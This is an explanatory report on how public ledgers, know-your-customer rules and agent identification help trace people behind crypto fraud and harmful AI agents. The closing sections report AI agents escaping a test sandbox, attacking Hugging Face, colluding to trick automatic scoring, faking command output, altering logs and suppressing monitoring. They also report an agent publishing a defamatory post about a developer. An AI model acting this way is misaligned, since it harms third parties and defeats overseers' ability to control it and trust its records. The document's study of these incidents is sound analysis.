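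The altered block is permanently on the Ethereum ledger, but it does not contain the brothers' names. Prosecutors alleged in their 2024 indictment that the brothers used shell companies and foreign exchanges to hide the proceeds, so company and account records probably helped identify them. The dispute at trial was whether the trades were a crime. Prosecutors called the scheme "tricks and deception", while the defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*.

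The defence also argued that neither Ethereum nor the software that assembled the blocks had terms of service, and that the bait came with no promise about the order of transactions. Prosecutors pointed out that, according to its specification, the software was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks. Its developers had also fixed the flaw within a day. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty that Ethereum had automatically charged the brothers for the invalid signature worked like a rule. Their lawyer said it was only a "disincentive". The penalty could be imposed without a court or the brothers' names, but it was evidently too small to outweigh a gain of $25 million.

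The jury could not agree after three weeks of trial and three days of deliberation, and the judge declared a mistrial (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Within days, prosecutors asked for a second trial (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025). In November 2026 a judge acquitted both men (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) attributes the acquittal to the fact that the false data the brothers put in the block's header had no effect on what the relay did.

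In both cases everyone could see the trades and the defendants were in custody or in court, yet the fraud charges failed. More identification would not have helped the prosecution, but clear terms of use might have, since both defences relied on the lack of them. Trial judges in the same Manhattan court made both decisions, and a successful appeal in Eisenberg's case could change the law they applied.

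### A group that claimed to have nobody in charge

Ooki DAO was meant to leave regulators with nobody to sue. From 2019, the company bZeroX ran an Ethereum platform where anyone with a wallet could make leveraged bets on crypto prices. It did not register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, or check its customers' identities. In August 2021 it handed the platform to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members governed the software by voting with tokens. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes a founder telling users that when regulators demanded compliance, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

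The blockchain recorded the trades and the votes under addresses. The names came from the earlier company, whose founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had never been anonymous. The CFTC (2022) settled with the company and the two men for $250,000 and sued the DAO on the same day. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association of everyone who had voted with the tokens.

Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member, and might then have been liable for what the DAO had done. The case went ahead anyway, because American courts can rule against a party that knows of a lawsuit and ignores it.

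The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) shows how much the case still depended on identified people. The court based its jurisdiction over the DAO partly on token holders who had voted from the United States. It also cited evidence that Kistner had acted for the DAO and Bean had advertised its software on Twitter while both were in the country. An association whose members were all unknown would have been harder to connect to any place.

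The court fined the DAO $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the removal of its website. The order also applied to companies that hosted the site or registered its address (CFTC, 2023). This part of the judgment could be enforced without naming any member, since a hosting company can take a site down without knowing who owns it. But removing a website doesn't remove the software from the blockchain, where people with the technical skill can still use it.

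The judgment is a limited precedent because the court took the CFTC's factual claims as true when nobody disputed them. One CFTC commissioner had also objected to the settlement with the founders, which held them personally liable for the DAO's violations because they had held voting tokens. In a private lawsuit over the same platform, a California court went further, accepting at an early stage that a DAO could be a partnership in which each holder of governance tokens might owe the full amount of any damages, according to the law firm Proskauer. If other courts agree, the members of a DAO with no company behind it who can be found might have to pay for those who can't.

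### Sanctions on a program

Tornado Cash also raised the question of whether the government can punish software itself. It is an Ethereum mixer, meaning software that breaks the public link between payments. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool. Later they withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits. The public ledger shows every deposit and withdrawal, but not which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

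In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered billions of dollars through it, including more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for North Korea. The government could not arrest the thieves, so it sanctioned the tool they used.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the mixer's core programs were not property, because in 2020 their developers had given up the ability to change them. Nobody could own the programs or stop anyone else, including the North Koreans, from using them. The judges acknowledged the harm but left it to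 Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the developers. They did not need to unmask him because he had worked on the project under his own name. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. He asked the judge to acquit him, and DL News reported in early 2026 that a hearing was due in April.

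The case gives some support to the worry that demands for accountability will fall on whoever is easiest to find, because Storm did not steal the coins that passed through the mixer. But prosecutors argued that he and his partners ran a business around the software and profited from it, and the appeals ruling on the software itself did not settle that issue.

### Bybit and an offender out of reach

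In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with the web page employees used to approve transfers, so the employees signed away control of a wallet when they thought they were making a routine payment.

In this case, the ledger helped investigators identify the thieves. Within a day, independent investigators had linked the thieves' addresses to those used in earlier thefts that experts blamed on North Korea. Five days after the theft, the FBI publicly attributed it to North Korea, published a list of the addresses, and asked exchanges and other services to refuse the money. The identification still depended on knowledge from outside the ledger, because someone first had to connect the earlier thefts to North Korea.

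Naming North Korea's government as responsible for the Bybit theft did not bring anyone to trial, because American police cannot make arrests there. It also did little to recover the money. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive reported that about 69% of the funds were still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced, and less than 4% had been frozen by exchanges and others. Customers avoided a loss, even though nobody could reach the thieves, because they had an identifiable company to rely on and Bybit covered the losses itself, partly with borrowed ether.

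The trail's main practical use was to tell other businesses which coins to refuse, which in Bovens's terms is control rather than accountability. These warnings work when the businesses cooperate and act before the coins move again.

### How much credit the ledger deserves

Supporters of public ledgers can reasonably cite the Bitfinex case. The thief had deleted the exchange's own logs, but investigators could still see the transfers on the ledger years later. Lichtenstein told one exchange that he was selling bitcoins he had acquired as an early investor, and Morgan said that hers were gifts from him in 2014 and 2015. Janczewski used the ledger to expose these lies: he could show that most of the money in their accounts at that exchange had come from accounts opened in 2017, after the theft. Without the public trail, the gift card would have looked like an ordinary purchase, and nothing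 would have visibly connected the identified accounts to the crime.

But the ledger had shown the stolen coins since the first day, and this did not deter the theft or lead to the return of any coins. Investigators identified a person through exchange records, an internet connection and a delivery address, and they recovered coins using a decrypted file. In the Ooki and Tornado Cash cases, the names came from earlier public activity, and Eisenberg identified himself. Bybit is the best example of attribution from transactions, but it led to a state rather than a person whom a court could try.

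The two readings are compatible. A public ledger preserves transactions, so investigators who eventually learn who controls an address can trace that person's activity back over years. This is an advantage over a private log that its owner can delete. But it helps only if the offender at some point leaves identifying information with a service, on a device or in a community. Someone who converts stolen crypto into dollars usually has to do so. The operator of a dishonest agent might instead spend the proceeds on computing power and other agents' services, which would leave fewer such traces.

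Identifying a thief is also less useful when it takes years. Five and a half years passed between the Bitfinex theft and the arrests. The bitcoins were worth more than sixty times as much by then, which made the recovery very large, but most stolen goods don't appreciate. A buyer cheated by an agent would want the money back much sooner.

### The cases that never reach court

The six cases show ways that public transactions can lead to a name, but not how often they do, because prosecutors seldom file a case until they have a name. The hundreds of thousands of rug pulls counted on public ledgers suggest that most frauds never lead to a case, but nobody has matched those frauds against prosecutions.

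The cases also involve unusually large sums. Bitfinex offered up to 5% of any property recovered, a potential reward of more than $400 million, and Janczewski acknowledges that companies that gave the government information may have hoped for a share. Tracing firms, specialist agents and years of work are affordable when billions of dollars are missing, but not for the $300 fraud in the wallet case.

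Offenders who end up in court may also have been more careless than those who don't. Lichtenstein sent stolen coins to an account with his photograph on file and kept his private keys in online storage. A more careful thief might have done neither, and the methods of thieves who are never caught don't appear in affidavits. Exchange records are therefore prominent in successful cases partly because of selection. These cases show that the records can identify people who use exchanges under their own names, but they provide little evidence about people who avoid exchanges.

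The selection can also make ledgers look less useful than they are. Affidavits contain only enough evidence to justify an arrest or a search, and investigators may prefer not to explain their tracing methods. Some offenders may have quietly returned money after someone traced them, and others may have been deterred by the prospect of being traced, so neither group would have gone to trial. Several of the cases here became famous because the law was unsettled, so disputes over legality are probably more common in this sample than among ordinary thefts.

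| Case | What the ledger showed | What supplied the name | What followed, as of late 2026 | What failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex | The stolen coins, from 2016 onwards | Identified exchange accounts, internet and delivery records | Guilty pleas, five years in prison for Lichtenstein, most coins seized | Arrests took more than five years |
| Mango Markets | The inflated trades and the borrowing | Eisenberg's own announcement | $67 million returned by agreement, an unrelated prison sentence | Two convictions vacated, acquittal on the third, under appeal |
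| Ooki DAO | Trades and votes by address | The earlier company and its public founders | $250,000 settlement, $643,542 default judgment, order to remove the website | No member appeared for the DAO |
| Tornado Cash | Deposits and withdrawals, but not which belonged together | Storm's public work on the project | Sanctions lifted, Storm convicted on one of three charges in 2025 | The court held that the core software was not property |
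| Peraire-Bueno | The bait, the bots' trades and the altered block | Probably company and account records | Mistrial in 2025, acquittal of both brothers in 2026 | Prosecutors did not establish fraud |
| Bybit | The stolen ether and its links to earlier thefts | Those links, combined with intelligence about North Korea | Public attribution, a small share of the money frozen | The offender is beyond the reach of the courts |

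## What know-your-customer rules achieve

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require exchanges to ask for documents such as Lichtenstein's driving licence. Governments first wrote these rules for banks. Some researchers and companies now want similar checks on customers who rent computing power for AI or let agents spend money. The long record of KYC in finance is the best available guide to what those checks would do.

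### How the checks work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards behind know-your-customer rules. Countries put its 40 recommendations into their own laws, and FATF lists the countries that fall short. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the duties of American banks and proposes similar ones for AI compute providers.

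Suppose a company wants a bank account for the money its AI sales agent earns. The bank collects the company's name, address and registration details and checks them against official records. It must then identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. US ownership-reporting rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company. If another company holds the shares, the bank must follow the chain until it reaches a person.

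The bank also assesses each customer's risk and checks riskier customers more closely. Once the account is open, the bank watches for payments that don't fit the customer's business and reports suspicious ones to a government agency, which in the US is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, which reproduces FATF's standard on customer checks, a bank that suspects money laundering should try to identify the customer and the owner even if an exemption would normally apply.

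The "travel rule" requires identifying details to accompany a payment from one firm to the next. FATF (2025) revised this rule in June 2025, and by the end of 2030, cross-border payments of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals will have to carry a name, address and date of birth. The duty starts with the financial institution that takes the customer's instruction, and card purchases of goods and services stay exempt from most of it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that FATF did not apply the revised rule directly to crypto firms.

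The European Union has gone further on crypto. Since December 2024, its Regulation 2023/1113 has required crypto firms to send identifying details with every transfer, however small. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet that no firm manages, the crypto firm must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet. But the regulation doesn't cover a transfer between two such wallets with no firm involved.

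Many agent payments would fall outside these rules. The average x402 payment is about 24 cents, and even the 300-dollar fraud in the wallet case is below FATF's threshold. If the buyer and the seller both manage their own wallets, no bank or exchange takes the payment instruction, so nobody has a duty to ask for a name unless regulators decide that the facilitator has one.

### Ownership records in the United States

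The Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to give American investigators a central record of who owns companies. From January 2024, most companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension*, exempted US companies and US persons. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered in the US must still report their foreign owners.

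The Treasury argues that the duty burdened millions of law-abiding business owners. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they say the rule exempts nearly every entity Congress meant to cover and the deletion could deprive investigators of evidence. The exemption remains in effect while the case continues, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun the deletion.

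Banks must separately identify the owners of companies that open accounts. But an American company that runs agents from a crypto wallet without opening a bank account could avoid both the register and bank identity checks. EU law, in contrast, requires member states to keep registers of beneficial owners.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

The best evidence on whether firms follow KYC rules comes from a field experiment reported in *Global Shell Games*, in which the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tried to obtain shell companies. These companies have no real business but can hold bank accounts and other assets. Specialist providers sell them online for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, often within days. FATF's rules require shell companies to be traceable to their real owners, so in practice the provider has to check the buyer's identity.

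The researchers posed as 21 consultants from different countries and emailed 3,773 providers around the world. Each consultant wanted to limit legal liability, reduce taxes and keep the business confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers approached most providers twice, at least three months apart. They counted a provider as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy.

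Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report the results alongside those of a repeat ten years later.

| Result, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Provider asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Provider asked for uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Provider asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

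In the first round, 616 of the 7,146 approaches, or 22% of those that got a reply, led to an offer that required no identification. A customer would have had to contact about 11 providers to get such an offer in the first round and about 10 in the second. Compliance had not visibly improved after a decade of new ownership rules. The difference between the rounds is too small to show that it got worse, especially as the team searched for providers more thoroughly the second time and some of the earlier ones had closed.

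Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in offshore centres. A customer needed more than 25 approaches to get one from an offshore centre, but only about 10 in the countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. In the United States, 78% of approaches got no answer, but 336 found a provider willing to sell, and in 274 of those cases the provider required no identification. Findley and colleagues also compared providers' behaviour with a score for each country's laws in 2010. Countries with stricter laws tended to have stricter providers, but the score accounted for about 17% of the variation between countries, so it was a poor guide to what any one country's providers would do.

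FATF expects firms to take more care with riskier customers, and the experiment varied the emails to test whether they do. Most providers treated obviously risky customers much like ordinary ones. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that offering to pay extra reduced compliance, as did signs that the customer might be corrupt. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) reports that providers were warier of links to terrorism. American providers also reacted to a false statement that the US tax agency enforced the ownership standards.

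That reaction fits the history of American banking. Egan and Heim recount that between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Customers learned to split large sums into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

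The experiment measured only whether providers offered to form a company, and some might have asked for documents before taking payment. A shell company also needs a bank account to handle ordinary money, which gives a bank another chance to check identity. Still, the researchers dealt with providers entirely by email and under invented names, and a language-model agent could now write those emails at almost no cost.

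### When the name is wrong

A provider can follow every rule and still record the wrong person. In New Zealand, a court convicted Lu Zhang, whose name was on a shell company's papers, of 74 counts of giving a false address. Findley and colleagues recount in their book that the court quickly discharged her when it became clear she knew nothing of any other crimes. Zhang was a straw owner, the corporate version of the straw principal that Arbel and colleagues describe. Checking documents does little against straw owners because the documents are genuine. FATF has added definitions of "nominator" and "nominee shareholder or director" to its standards, which helps where the nominee admits the arrangement.

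Registers that nobody verifies are even worse. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues wrote, the British company register listed an owner called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. That entry looked false, but a plausible invented name would have attracted no attention.

Criminals can also use stolen documents, or pay to use an account that has already passed identity checks. A later check can catch what the first one missed, as when an exchange froze accounts that the couple in the Bitfinex case held in strangers' names.

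A bank or cloud company may deal only with a lawyer, a company-formation agent or a reseller, and never meet the final customer. It then depends on that intermediary's checks. Customers can look for the most careless intermediary, and the shell-company experiment suggests that careless ones are easy to find.

Honest people without the right documents can fail checks that a criminal with a straw owner would pass. AI companies have begun to face this problem. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may ask people whose accounts it has flagged for a selfie and a scan of a passport or driver's licence. The company presents this as a way to appeal without losing the account, and says it affects a small subset of users. Someone who has neither document may be unable to appeal this way.

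### What the system costs and recovers

The most quoted estimate comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that the anti-money-laundering system has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the sums behind this figure. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

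None of these figures is solid, and Pol calls the data "poorly validated". The United Nations estimates that between $800 billion and $2 trillion is laundered each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). Recoveries of $3 billion would be 0.15% to 0.4% of that, which is higher than Pol's figure but still tiny. The amount recovered can also jump from year to year. The Bitfinex coins agents seized in 2022 were alone worth more than Pol's estimate of annual recoveries worldwide.

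The cost figures come largely from industry. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, that work against financial crime cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. That total includes monitoring payments and screening for sanctions, so checking identities costs far less.

Supporters of identification can fairly object that recovered money is the wrong measure, because it leaves out thieves who gave up when they could not cash out and prosecutions that depended on an account record. Nobody has a good estimate of either. But research on wider effects is discouraging. Sproat (2023), in *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?*, found costs in the billions of pounds and no significant impact on drug trafficking or the revenue of organised criminals. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*,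 consider the American system expensive and apparently far from effective, though they want to improve it rather than abolish it. In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate", and complained that firms were ticking boxes instead of thinking about risk.

No study separates the effect of identity checks from that of monitoring and reporting, so we can't tell from the whole system's poor results whether the checks are worthwhile. Given those results, though, it is hard to argue from KYC's record in finance that extending it to AI would sharply reduce misconduct.

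### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers rent them from a few cloud companies. Egan and Heim want those companies to run know-your-customer checks on any customer whose project uses more than a set amount of computation. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, a leading model in 2023 that cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they could measure a project's computation without looking at the customer's data.

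A provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer crossed it, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. It could also cut off access at any time, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled. The rules would therefore let providers control access to computing power as well as identify who was using it.

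Egan and Heim expected customers to evade the rules in the same ways bank customers do. A developer might split a large project among several providers so that each part stayed under the threshold. Providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, but competitors who share these lists may need protection from antitrust law. A developer might also hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that the new American register of company owners would make this harder, but it no longer covers American companies.

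In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed broader checks. Its draft rule would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the draft to executive orders from 2021 and 2023, and notes that the identification duties concern foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, listed the draft as unfinished in March 2025.

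It seems to have gone no further. In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still urging the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* adds that Microsoft wants the checks to cover intermediaries and to continue after the customer gains access. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill from June 2026 that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

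A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres and their suppliers therefore have reason to find out who owns a customer, which a shell company conceals. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so a fraudulent agent run by a US customer would not trigger it.

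The seller in the wallet case would fall below all of the large thresholds, because the agent could run on a single rented server or on the operator's own computer. Egan and Heim suggest light identification for all cloud accounts, with full checks reserved for the largest projects. They also mention a risk that banks never had to consider: an AI model could behave like a computer worm and try to rent machines to copy itself onto. Requiring every customer to be a legitimate legal entity would hinder such a model, but it would get past the requirement if it could persuade or pay a person to open the account.

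### Knowing the agent as well as the customer

When an agent pays for something, the payment company may know who the account holder is but not whether they authorised that purchase. "Know your agent" schemes would add checks on the software, so that the seller or payment company would learn which agent was paying, whom it acted for and what it was allowed to spend.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) outline a version of these rules for AI agents, which came out of a workshop with 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators. They would vary the checks with the risk. People show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents might likewise need identification to open accounts, rent AI chips or order biological materials, but not to make ordinary purchases. A registry would record each agent's principal, so most sellers would never see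 a name.

Hadfield and colleagues are more doubtful about extending KYC across the economy, which they call "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly". If payment companies restrict agents too tightly, agents may switch to cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identities by default. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies could instead train agents to refuse crypto transactions unless a human explicitly requests them. That might restrain an honest user's agent, but a fraudster could choose a model without such training.

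### The price of a false name

A KYC check makes a new identity more expensive even when it yields the wrong name. If marketplaces accepted agents only from customers who had passed one, the dishonest seller in the wallet case could no longer start again for a network fee, and would need another person's documents or another company. A shell company costs a few hundred dollars or more, which is about as much as the seller gained from the fraud. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, this is a higher reset cost, and it can deter cheating even if no court ever finds the operator.

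This works only if the marketplace links all of a customer's agents to each other. Otherwise an operator can buy one company, register a thousand agents under it and spread the cost over a thousand frauds. Honest operators must also pass the check, and those without documents may be unable to.

Someone stealing millions can easily afford to set up a shell company and pay a straw owner. A cloud provider or exchange could then give investigators a verified name within hours, but the name could belong to someone like Lu Zhang, who had no idea what the company was doing.

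## How AI agents have been traced after causing harm

A verified customer name helps a victim only if someone can connect the agent's actions to that customer's account. Most capable agents call a language model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. The victim can see what the agent did but usually not whose model it used, while the model provider can see which account sent each request but not what the agent did with the reply. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match the victim's records to the provider's. Investigators had no such procedure in the best-known incidents of 2026, and in one of them the operator's name never became public.

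### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. Staff had shut the intruder out, reported the incident to law enforcement and used a language model to help reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. But they didn't know which model the agents ran on or whether a provider hosted it.

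According to Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes a later report from the company, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. Few victims could reconstruct this much. Without those logs, the investigators would have had to work mainly from traces on their own systems.

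The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the models got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the tasks. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

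The two companies investigated separately until 20 July. Most of the sequence below comes from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Does not know that its agents are responsible | Announces the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | Receives the enquiry |
| 19 July | Investigates an alert about unusual activity in its research systems and links it to ExploitGym | Still does not know the source |
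| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and gets in touch | Replies that it has already replaced two of them, and that the same outside account and an OpenAI hostname appear in its own evidence |
| 21 July | Announces that its models carried out the attack | Continues the investigation jointly with OpenAI |

The stolen credentials connected the two investigations because both companies had found them. Citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when Hugging Face replied that the credentials no longer worked.

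The hostname might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. But Hugging Face learned the source within four days of the disclosure because OpenAI searched its own records and shared what it found, which a fraudster would not do. That was still a week after the last recorded action, too late to help stop the attack.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI was running the agents on its own network, so it didn't have to work out who was behind them, but it still missed earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, where agents were exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

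The store failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials, but resumed this kind of testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the earlier messages meant. The company had the agents' identity and detailed logs before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not stop the tests in time.

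Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined what the agents had done and why. METR evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

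Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. An outsider could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records, which showed what the agents did but not why.

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the researchers had, an agent deliberately faked the recorded output of a command. The fakes the researchers saw were all crude, easily noticed tests. Agents also altered some activity logs, but not the ones OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. Logs can therefore serve as evidence about an agent only if the agent cannot write to them. Ideally, someone other than the operator should hold a copy too, since the operator may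 also have reason to change them.

METR's investigation was independent and unpaid, but narrow. OpenAI supplied the data, and the scope it agreed with METR left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

### What followed once OpenAI was named

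Regulators could act because OpenAI is a company with an address and assets. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

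California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

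The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Neither remedy is meant to compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

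The lawsuit does not depend on working out which of the 700 agents did what. Like the ministries in Bovens's account of many hands, OpenAI can answer for the whole group and sort out the causes internally. But the state relies heavily on OpenAI's records. Bonta complains that the extent of the violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

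### An anonymous apology

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a small change to matplotlib. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

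The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The rejected code, the blog post and the account's later activity were all public, but Shambaugh couldn't tell who was running the agent, which kept operating.

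The operator got in touch anonymously in mid-February. According to Shambaugh's follow-up to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator said the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. It also reports that the operator apologised and claimed neither to have ordered the post nor to have read it before it appeared.

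Two features of this arrangement would have made the agent harder to trace. The isolated machine protected the operator's personal data from leaks, and also kept it from anyone investigating the agent. According to Shambaugh, the operator also switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. He noted that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

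In Bovens's terms, Shambaugh received an explanation but couldn't question the person who gave it or impose a consequence. He couldn't check whether the operator had really known nothing about the post, and he had nobody to sue. Shambaugh also had much more to lose, because his reputation was attached to his legal name and years of work, while the agent's name belonged to a new account that the operator could abandon.

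### Accounts that build trust or pose as several people

Another agent appeared on GitHub in February 2026 under the pseudonym Kai Gritun and spent its first weeks building a good record. In *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a report for the software security company Socket, Gooding found that it opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) in 95 projects within two weeks of creating its account. Maintainers accepted several, including some in major projects such as Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn. The agent also wrote directly to maintainers, and its GitHub profile didn't disclose that it was an AI.

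This activity involved no attack, so there was no harm to trace. But it weakens reputation as a safeguard, which depends on a good record being slow and hard to replace. An agent that can make about seven contributions a day, some of them good enough for established projects, can replace a lost record much faster than a volunteer who contributes in the evenings. Detecting fake reviews wouldn't help, because the work was real.

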